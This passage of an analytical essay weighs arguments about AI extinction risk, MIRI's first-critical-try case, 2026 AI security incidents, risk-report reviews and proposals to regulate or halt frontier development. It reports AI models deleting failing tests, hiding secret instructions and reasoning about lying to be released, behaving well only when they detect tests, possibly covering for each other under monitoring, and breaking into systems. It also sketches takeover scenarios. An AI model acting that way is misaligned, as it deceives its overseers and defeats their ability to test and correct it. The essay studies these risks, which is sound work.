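AIs could also save people without saving the Earth. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the planet would take probably less than a billionth of the AIs' resources. Keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take less, and storing them as digital copies might take only a trillionth. An AI with a very faint preference for human survival could choose the option that used the fewest resources.

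In *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (Truthdig, 2023), Émile Torres, a philosopher who once found the case for extinction somewhat convincing, doubts that anyone has plausibly explained how everyone would die. Bostrom imagined microscopic factories spreading unnoticed across the world, then producing nerve gas or mosquito-like robots everywhere at once. Yudkowsky suggested a mild cold that alters the brain so that a certain sound makes people obedient. He also suggested bacteria-like machines that live on air and sunlight, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Torres replies that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and finds none for these scenarios.

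Torres expects two answers. The first is that a superintelligence's technology would look like magic to us, as a smartphone would to a Neanderthal. Torres replies that if the AI can do anything, it might just as well do something harmless, and there is nothing sensible left to discuss. The second is that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because the loss would be so great. Torres replies that the same reasoning would stop people from sneezing if somebody warned them that their next sneeze would destroy the universe.

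Both replies are convincing against a danger with no known mechanism. But Torres mostly criticises scenarios of deliberate attack with exotic weapons, whereas waste heat is a familiar by-product of industry. It would also reach people in remote places without anyone having to find them, because they share the same atmosphere. However, producing enough heat would take an enormous industry, and people would have years to notice the machines multiplying and the weather getting hotter. Some might survive for a long time in cooled shelters or near the poles. Torres's demand for a mechanism is therefore stronger against the earlier steps, in which an AI builds that industry and nobody manages to stop it.

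Greenblatt does not think the exact figure should change what people do about AI. A takeover that everyone survived would still leave humanity powerless, and Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10% or 90%. One of Soares's readers argued that the difference matters more than this, because most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so warnings of near-certain death need to be accurate. By the same standard, climate campaigners should not say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares answered that his essay had explained only why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, and that whether an AI would be completely indifferent was a separate question.

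## Could society learn from its failures, as it does with cars and weapons?

People usually make a dangerous technology safer by using it, watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. This works only if people notice the failure, survive it, and can then find its cause and stop or change the system before it fails in the same way again.

| Condition | Car crash | Weapon malfunction | Superintelligence with its own infrastructure |
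|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | Yes, usually within minutes | Usually, though a mistake can look like a deliberate attack | Perhaps too late, if it hides its aims |
| People survive | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone, unless it starts a nuclear war | Possibly nobody |
| Investigators can find the cause | Yes, from the car's records | Often, although armies keep secrets | Doubtful |
| Somebody can stop or change it | Yes, through a recall | Usually, by withdrawing the weapon | No, if it can defend its own power supply |

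Within about five weeks of a Cruise robotaxi dragging a woman along a San Francisco street, the company recalled every car with the same fault. The US Army was slower to correct its Patriot missile batteries in 2003. They shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. But the army could still withdraw the batteries, study them and retrain their crews.

A superintelligence with its own infrastructure might meet none of the conditions. If it was misaligned and knew that people would switch it off, it would have a reason to behave well until they no longer could. People might have welcomed its factories for years as a source of cheap goods. By the time its aims were obvious, it might have overheated the planet or killed the people who could build it a rival. Any survivors would struggle to find the cause, because engineers cannot read a model's goals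 from the numbers in its network. Even if they found it, they could not cut off the power to machines that ran and defended their own power stations.

An AI that failed before it had its own infrastructure would be much easier to correct, since people could switch off its data centres and study what was left. This helps explain why Soares expects humanity to muddle through the harms of AI that stops short of superintelligence. After chatbots encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, families sued and OpenAI added parental controls. This came too late for the teenagers who died, but societies usually learn this way. Soares's view is less convincing for slow harms. If people rely on chatbots until their own thinking weakens, as Hagens fears, they may also get worse at noticing the problem.

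### The first critical try

MIRI argues that developers will have to align a superintelligence on the first critical try, meaning the first time that a system capable of defeating them has a real chance to do so. Today's developers work by trial and error, finding bad behaviour, training the model to stop, and looking for more. They can do this because the failures are survivable. The first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave no chance to try again, so developers would have to learn how to prevent it by studying weaker systems. But MIRI expects that many of the problems that matter for superintelligence will not appear in weaker systems at all.

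Tests are especially unreliable if the system can detect them. MIRI compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with great power by watching them play a board game while they know you are watching. If a fault in a car shows up in 1% of tests, the chance that the car passes 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, so a clean record is strong evidence that the fault is absent. But an AI that would turn on its developers if it could win, and that detects every test and behaves well in it, would pass all 1,000 tests just as a trustworthy AI would, so the results can't help the developers tell which of the two they have.

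Training could make this worse. If developers reject every version of a model that has dangerous thoughts, they may end up with one that hides such thoughts. MIRI cites an experiment from January 2024 in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept the instructions secret when tested and reasoned, rather incompetently, about when to lie so that the company would release it. MIRI worries that because early models are bad at deception, observers will conclude that deception is harmless.

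The argument applies whether AI improves suddenly or gradually. Yudkowsky compares developers to people raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow, it eventually becomes strong enough to burn the city down. Its owners must learn the right lessons from it while it is still too small to do so. A hundred people each raising a dragon would face the same problem.

### Would there be years of near-human AI?

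Several critics of MIRI's *The Problem* share its fear of an AI takeover but think it leaves out an important period. For some years before superintelligence, there may be AIs about as good as skilled people at programming, research and other remote work. The danger would then be much harder to ignore. Researchers could study when these AIs become misaligned and test remedies on them. They could also use them to do safety research, guard against stronger systems, or do jobs that nobody would trust a superintelligence with.

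Near-human AIs might be misaligned too, but the critics think people could probably contain them. One critic estimated that a three-year window of this kind would make takeover about a third as likely. Another gave a 60% chance that AIs would not secretly plot against people until somewhat after they had overtaken the best human experts at nearly everything. That critic gave about a 35% chance that people would also have enough time to hand safety research over to such AIs and that this would go well.

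Paul Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thinks developers can learn useful things from experiments and failures before then. Another critic pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though nobody has tested it there. A difference between the test and the real situation matters only if it affects whatever makes the machine work. MIRI therefore has to explain why an AI's ability to take over would make a safety method fail.

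Yudkowsky answers that many things would change at about the same time. The AI would become smarter than any person and then smarter than humanity as a whole, earlier AIs would have written it, and it would have options that it never had in training. He imagines two dozen such changes. Researchers see early signs of 12 and think of another six in advance, which leaves six that nobody has prepared for. If each of those six independently had a 1% chance of defeating the safety methods, the methods would survive all of them 94% of the time. At 10% each, they would survive 53% of the time, and at 50% each, less than 2%. Neither side can measure these probabilities.

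The critics' case is strongest if near-human AIs are not trying to deceive anyone, because experiments on them would then be informative and their help with safety research would be genuine. The case also depends on how long the window lasts. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If so, a window that would have lasted three years at the old pace would last 18 months. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, which would shorten the window further.

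Yudkowsky also doubts that companies would use the time well. He told critics that one of Anthropic's models was deleting tests that its code had failed instead of fixing the code, and that nobody had paused work on stronger models to solve this first. One critic replied that this was a different question from whether gradual progress would let people learn what they needed. These are different questions, but people would need both the opportunity to learn and the willingness to stop.

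### Did people correct the failures of 2026?

The break-ins by Claude models and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents were survivable, so they are a fair test of how well AI companies learn. The companies did not notice all of these incidents quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January break-in, and that Anthropic discovered it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

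The much wider search that followed found the same four incidents, which is some evidence that it worked. But it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an automated scan had flagged, and so to report misbehaviour by other Claude models. That is reasonable if the models are merely reckless, as Anthropic concluded, but it would be a serious weakness if they were covering for one another.

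Finding the cause took several attempts. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). By the end of August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the company had described both problems in earlier system cards, its published reports on its models' abilities and risks. It had therefore known about these flaws but had not managed to remove them before they contributed to real break-ins.

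The companies did change some things. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, to improve safety. AISI stopped routinely giving models internet access in its hacking tests. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published a report in August. A month later, METR's president described the incident to a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing on "rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

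It is less clear whether anyone has fixed the models. Newer Claude models behave better than Mythos 5 in similar tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models realising that they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models are just better at recognising tests, the apparent improvement might disappear outside them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also found that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

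Some of the companies' own mistakes could make monitoring harder. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, including grading models in ways that put pressure on their written reasoning, which may teach a model to write reasoning that looks innocent. The company had also let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions. A gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons went unnoticed for eleven months (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)).

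The critics can fairly say that warning signs appeared while AI was still too weak to do much damage, and that people learned from them, but MIRI can also fairly point out that developers knew about some of the flaws, failed to remove them and still built stronger models. None of these systems was trying to hide, so the record provides little evidence of how quickly people would detect one that was.

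### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this estimate on the claims that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment the company knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely. The last claim rested partly on the company's experience with its earlier models. MIRI distrusts this kind of inference from weaker systems to stronger ones. Anthropic acknowledged that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

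In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

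The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions during the company's checks.

If risk is low because models are weak, people would survive a failure but may still be unable to prevent one. The protection that weakness gives them shrinks as models become more capable. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because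 of what it expected from future models.

Cotra argues that nobody has established methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Companies report how models score on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks outside evaluators should spend less effort checking companies' vague claims and more producing and publishing evidence that other scientists can examine.

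### Safeguards before the failure

If people could not correct a failure afterwards, safeguards would have to be in place beforehand. Car regulators can allow a new car onto the road and recall it later, whereas nuclear regulators normally approve a reactor's design before anyone loads the fuel. For a superintelligence, even a thorough test before release might be too late, because the company would already be running the system on its own computers. Claude's break-ins happened during tests, not after release. The strictest safeguards would therefore apply before training, or at least before a company started using a new model.

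Companies can also drop voluntary safeguards. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy had removed the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show the risk was acceptable. He added that a second, weaker set of rules contained nothing binding on how the company used models internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility.

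### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026) wants the law to require some of these safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines legislation for the companies that build the most advanced models. They would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

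The evaluators would make someone more likely to notice a failure, and the wait would give them time to find its cause before the model influenced its successor. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

To estimate roughly how much the wait might slow progress, suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months and does no research during the wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months. With progress at about twice its old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, AI would still improve 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as it used to. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. The wait is useful mainly because it gives time for tests, so it helps only if the tests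 can find what is wrong.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, had called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Other critics think Amodei's approach leaves too much power with the companies. After Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially as Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The November plan partly answers this objection by asking for laws. But Anthropic had also shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden much state law, and Mowshowitz was not sure it was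 better than passing nothing.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff and gave up the right to veto their reports, although it can still require narrow redactions. This makes METR more independent than it was for the October review, but does not give it the power to stop a training run, which would have to come from a government.

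### The case for a halt

MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that somebody can build it without destroying humanity. This demand follows from the first-critical-try argument. If the decisive faults do not appear in weaker systems, waiting 90 days between models and testing them more carefully will not reveal them, and a company could pass every audit and still build a system it could not control.

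Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. MIRI would answer that a misaligned superintelligence would be just as deadly whichever country built it, so no country would gain by building it first. That answer persuades only people who already doubt that careful developers could control a superintelligence, because to anyone who thinks they could, it matters a great deal whether the most careful developers build it first.

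A serious drawback of waiting is that it would delay AI's benefits, which might include cures for diseases that now kill millions. Suppose a ten-year halt reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, that would save 80 million lives on average. The halt would lose more lives than it saved if AI could otherwise have prevented more than eight million deaths a year, about an eighth of all deaths. If the halt reduced the chance of extinction by ten points, AI would have to prevent more deaths than now occur. So people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about the halt, even if they value lives in the same way.

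Enforcing a halt would be hard but perhaps not hopeless. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could count the chips and inspect the data centres. But China and the United States would both have to agree, and so far they have only set up a hotline for AI incidents. As training methods improve, smaller and less conspicuous data centres will also be able to produce dangerous systems, so a long halt would get harder to enforce each year.

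People who expect several years of near-human AI might prefer to halt later, when AI could do much of the safety research but could not yet overpower anyone. This would make better use of the time, but only if someone could tell when AI had reached that point. METR was not confident in October that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly. A government that waited for the best moment to halt could therefore easily miss it.

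## Is the difference one of kind or only of degree?

A danger differs in kind from earlier ones if it has a property they lack, or if it passes a threshold beyond which the old remedies stop working. A fast car is more dangerous than a slow one, but seat belts, licences and recalls help with both, so that difference is only one of degree.

It is hard to find a wholly new property in advanced AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that planning, learning from feedback and copying software all have long histories. They think general AI is distinctive because it can combine such abilities and apply them to many kinds of task. They also warn that evidence of severe harm is not evidence of extinction, and that a claim of extinction needs a separate explanation of why nobody would survive or adapt.

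In the comparison below, the last column describes a system that does not exist: a misaligned superintelligence with its own infrastructure.

| | Self-driving car | Armed robot | Nuclear weapon | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of abilities | Driving | Finding and attacking targets | Exploding | Every mental task |
| Dependence on people | Owners, mechanics, power supply | Makers, commanders, suppliers | Makers, maintenance crews, leaders who order its use | None |
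| Ability to expand itself | None | None | None | Could double its industry repeatedly |
| Upper limit of harm | A few people per crash, perhaps 100 million in an extreme hijacking | As many people as its owners can supply weapons to kill | Billions, mostly through famine | Everyone |
| Correctability | High | Usually high | High for accidents, low for a large war | Possibly none |

The clearest difference is that advanced AI might be able to keep running and multiply without people, whereas cars, armed robots and nuclear weapons can do neither once people stop supplying them. The amount of harm possible does not settle whether the difference is one of kind, because nuclear weapons could already kill billions. Nor does a wide range of abilities, because today's general AI has that range and still depends on people.

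### A threshold for independence

Suppose an AI's machines, with no human help, make r new machines for every one that wears out. After n rounds of replacement, the stock is rⁿ times its original size. After 50 rounds, less than 8% of the original number remain if r is 0.95, but there are more than 11 times as many as at the start if r is 1.05. The two stocks would change by similar amounts in any one round, but people could defeat the AI with the shrinking one by going on strike and waiting for its machines to wear out. The threshold is r = 1, and a nuclear chain reaction has a similar one. It grows if each split atom causes, on average, more than one other atom to split, and dies out if it causes fewer.

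A small difference in self-sufficiency can therefore greatly change what people can do about a failure. An AI that passed the threshold would still be vulnerable to people bombing its factories, unless it could defend them or persuade people not to attack.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. They write this gap as a subtraction, but admit that the two quantities have no common scale. They add that the gap can widen without danger if the safeguards have margin to spare. The ratio r, which is close to zero for AI today, would be easier to measure.

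### Two mixed cases

Suppose an army puts a general AI in command of 100,000 armed drones, and the AI turns on its owners. Unlike the software in a single drone, this AI can plan a campaign, break into enemy networks and invent new tactics. If each drone killed ten people before it was destroyed, a million people would die. The AI would then need more drones to continue, and people could close the factories that make them. Unless the AI also ran those factories, this would be a terrible disaster, but one of a familiar kind.

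Workers can refuse to make drones only if they know what is happening and dare to stop. An AI that concealed its mutiny, or threatened the workers' families with the drones it had left, might keep the factories open for some time. Dictators have controlled armies and factories in much the same way. An AI's need for people therefore limits it only to the extent that those people are able to refuse.

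Suppose that a narrow AI for designing medicines helps someone make a dangerous virus. The tool has no plans of its own and works as its developers intended. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) compares AI risks along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intended and whether it comes from a human or an AI, and classes biological weapons as intentional harm by humans with the help of a capable model. The remedies are also familiar. Companies can check who uses their tools and block dangerous requests, and governments can respond to an outbreak with quarantines and vaccines.

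Yet the virus might kill far more people than the drones, because it copies itself and spreads from person to person. RAND's researchers found it harder to rule out extinction from engineered diseases than from nuclear weapons. A narrow tool could therefore contribute to an existential catastrophe without being a new kind of danger. Deciding which danger to work on first also requires knowing how likely each one is and how soon it could happen.

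### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will suddenly escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and object to treating it like a separate species. They expect its effects to spread slowly, because companies, professions and laws take time to change however fast the software improves.

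In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk given at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) gave the latest version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. They accept that advanced AI could transform society, but expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They want to reform institutions and build many defences against AI's risks. Alignment is only one of these defences, and they consider resilience, or society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. They also argue that many AI executives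 and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove every practical obstacle.

Part of Kapoor and colleagues' evidence comes from asking AI agents to do open-ended research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such work and tasks where success is easy to verify. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern, since a computer could check every step.

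The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which companies build superintelligence within a few years. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that hospitals and courts may take decades to adopt a new tool, but the most aggressive adopters determine the pace of change. It cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. The forecasters care most about AI companies, which face little regulation and can use a new model immediately to help build the next.

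Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because testing on real roads is slow and mistakes can cause serious harm. The forecasters answer that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They think the delay came from AI learning inefficiently from data, and that this could improve.

This is a good reply about software, but the forecasters concede that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where it needs robots and rebuilt factories. An AI would have to overcome those barriers before it could do without people. Rapid adoption by lawyers is weak evidence that it will, because a lawyer who consults a chatbot can stop at any time.

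The *AI 2027* authors and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, found that they agreed on more than they expected. In a joint 2025 essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if somebody built and deployed it within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether that will happen. Three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years.

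All of them also thought that in early 2029 AI would probably be unable to discover new science independently. Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis independently, but that result came a year after the essay and makes their expectation look cautious, at least for mathematics.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most important disagreement with *AI 2027* is about remedies. They think other ways of controlling AI can make up for imperfect alignment. *AI 2027* agrees for weaker systems, but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Resilience would help greatly against a botnet or a pandemic, but much less against a system that could keep growing while people tried to recover.

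### A catastrophe made of smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that an existential catastrophe need not involve superintelligence. In the type she calls decisive, a superintelligence causes a sudden, overwhelming disaster. In the accumulative type, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

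Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information start to riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they are drawn into wars.

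Gradual harm could pass a threshold even if AI never does more damage in one year than in the year before. Suppose AI does 5 points of damage to a society's institutions every year, and the society repairs 20% of the accumulated damage each year. The total levels off at 5/0.2, or 25 points. If the society then becomes less capable and repairs only 5% a year, the total climbs from 25 towards 100. If collapse comes at 60 points, it happens in the thirteenth year after the repair rate falls.

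People who worry mainly about superintelligence can accept this and still ask why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

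A misaligned superintelligence might deliberately try to stop survivors from rebuilding, unlike the hunger, war and broken machinery they would face after a collapse. This is a better reason to treat it as a separate kind of danger than the speed of the disaster, because a superintelligence could also take over gradually.

Kasirzadeh recommends that governments address both dangers, with central control over the most advanced AI and a network of regulators who watch for smaller harms that are starting to reinforce one another.

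### Existing AI as a risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the more modest and easier to defend claim that existing AI can make existential catastrophes from other causes more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord calls anything that does this an existential risk factor. A common example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity by itself but could lead governments to develop or use worse weapons.

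If the United States and China each feared that the other would win an AI race, both might neglect safety, cooperate less on other dangers and come closer to war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also worry that technology companies have become hard for governments to regulate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $183 billion in one year, which would have ranked it 54th among countries by economic output. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

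The size of an indirect effect depends on two probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century and a 5% chance that such a war would lead to an existential catastrophe, which gives a risk of 1%. If existing AI raised the chance of war to 30% without gaining any new abilities, the risk would rise to 1.5%.

MIRI could accept all this, and might add that a race makes companies more likely to build a misaligned superintelligence. But its leaders think extinction is very likely unless governments intervene, so they would regard half a percentage point as minor. Someone who thought superintelligence posed a 1% risk would regard that half point as a large part of the problem.

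### Benthall's argument from narrow tasks

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that the supposedly new risks of superintelligence can be understood in terms of well-understood narrow tasks, above all prediction. He was answering Nick Bostrom, who had warned that recursive self-improvement might let an AI rapidly overtake humanity. Bostrom's model is

dI/dt = O/R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is its resistance to improvement. If O rises with intelligence and R stays the same, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that R might rise too, because the easy improvements come first.

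For example, suppose intelligence (I) starts at 1 and O is always I + 1. If R stays at 2, intelligence reaches about 296 after ten units of time. If R is also I + 1, growth starts at the same rate but never speeds up, and intelligence reaches only 11 in the same time.

Benthall then lists four ways for a system to get better at prediction. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations were perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better assumptions (a prior), but it has no intelligent way to choose them before seeing data. Or it could gather better data, but that depends on the outside world. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely and that people should worry more about who stores and controls data.

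Later progress has overtaken several of his premises:

- He considered improvement through better algorithms "particularly limited". There must be a limit somewhere, but AI was nowhere near it in 2015. Developers have since found far more efficient methods, and by METR's estimate AI itself is now speeding up their work.
- His claim that a system cannot improve its prior applies to an idealised reasoner with a fixed design. Developers can redesign a neural network so that its successor learns more from the same data. A model trained on human writing also brings what it has learned to every new task.
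- He treated data and hardware as things a system could not easily get for itself. AlphaGo Zero produced its own data by playing millions of games, and GPT-5 designed thousands of experiments for a robotic laboratory. Companies, meanwhile, keep giving AI more chips.

Other parts of his argument have held up better. Some experiments still take months, and Cotra's estimates account for discoveries becoming harder to make. Nobody knows whether these limits will keep AI's growth steady or only delay explosive growth.

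But steady growth would not make AI safe, as Yudkowsky's comparison with a dragon illustrates. In the example above, the slower system still becomes 11 times as intelligent as it was at the start, if intelligence can be measured in that way. A danger can also be broad even if it can be divided into narrow tasks, because a system that could predict how computer networks, markets and people would behave could use all three predictions in one plan.

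### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics object mainly to the attention that the argument about superintelligence gets. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) cites as a leading example of this criticism. If such critics are right, calling superintelligence a different kind of danger could make biased software, lost jobs and misinformation seem trivial.

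*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that stylistic differences would not affect the results.

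Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk had these effects:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
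| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

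Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researchers corrected the p-values for this. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result in the table that looks like distraction. It narrowly missed the 5% threshold, and the third experiment did not reproduce it.

Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms, whichever headlines they had read.

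But a survey participant can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, whereas a regulator who assigns an inspector to one has to take that inspector away from the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as if it were human, therefore concludes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

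Talk of extinction may also fail to move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Campaigners who fear superintelligence might therefore win more support by talking about those topics, but laws that protect workers and children from today's chatbots would not necessarily stop a company from building a superintelligence.
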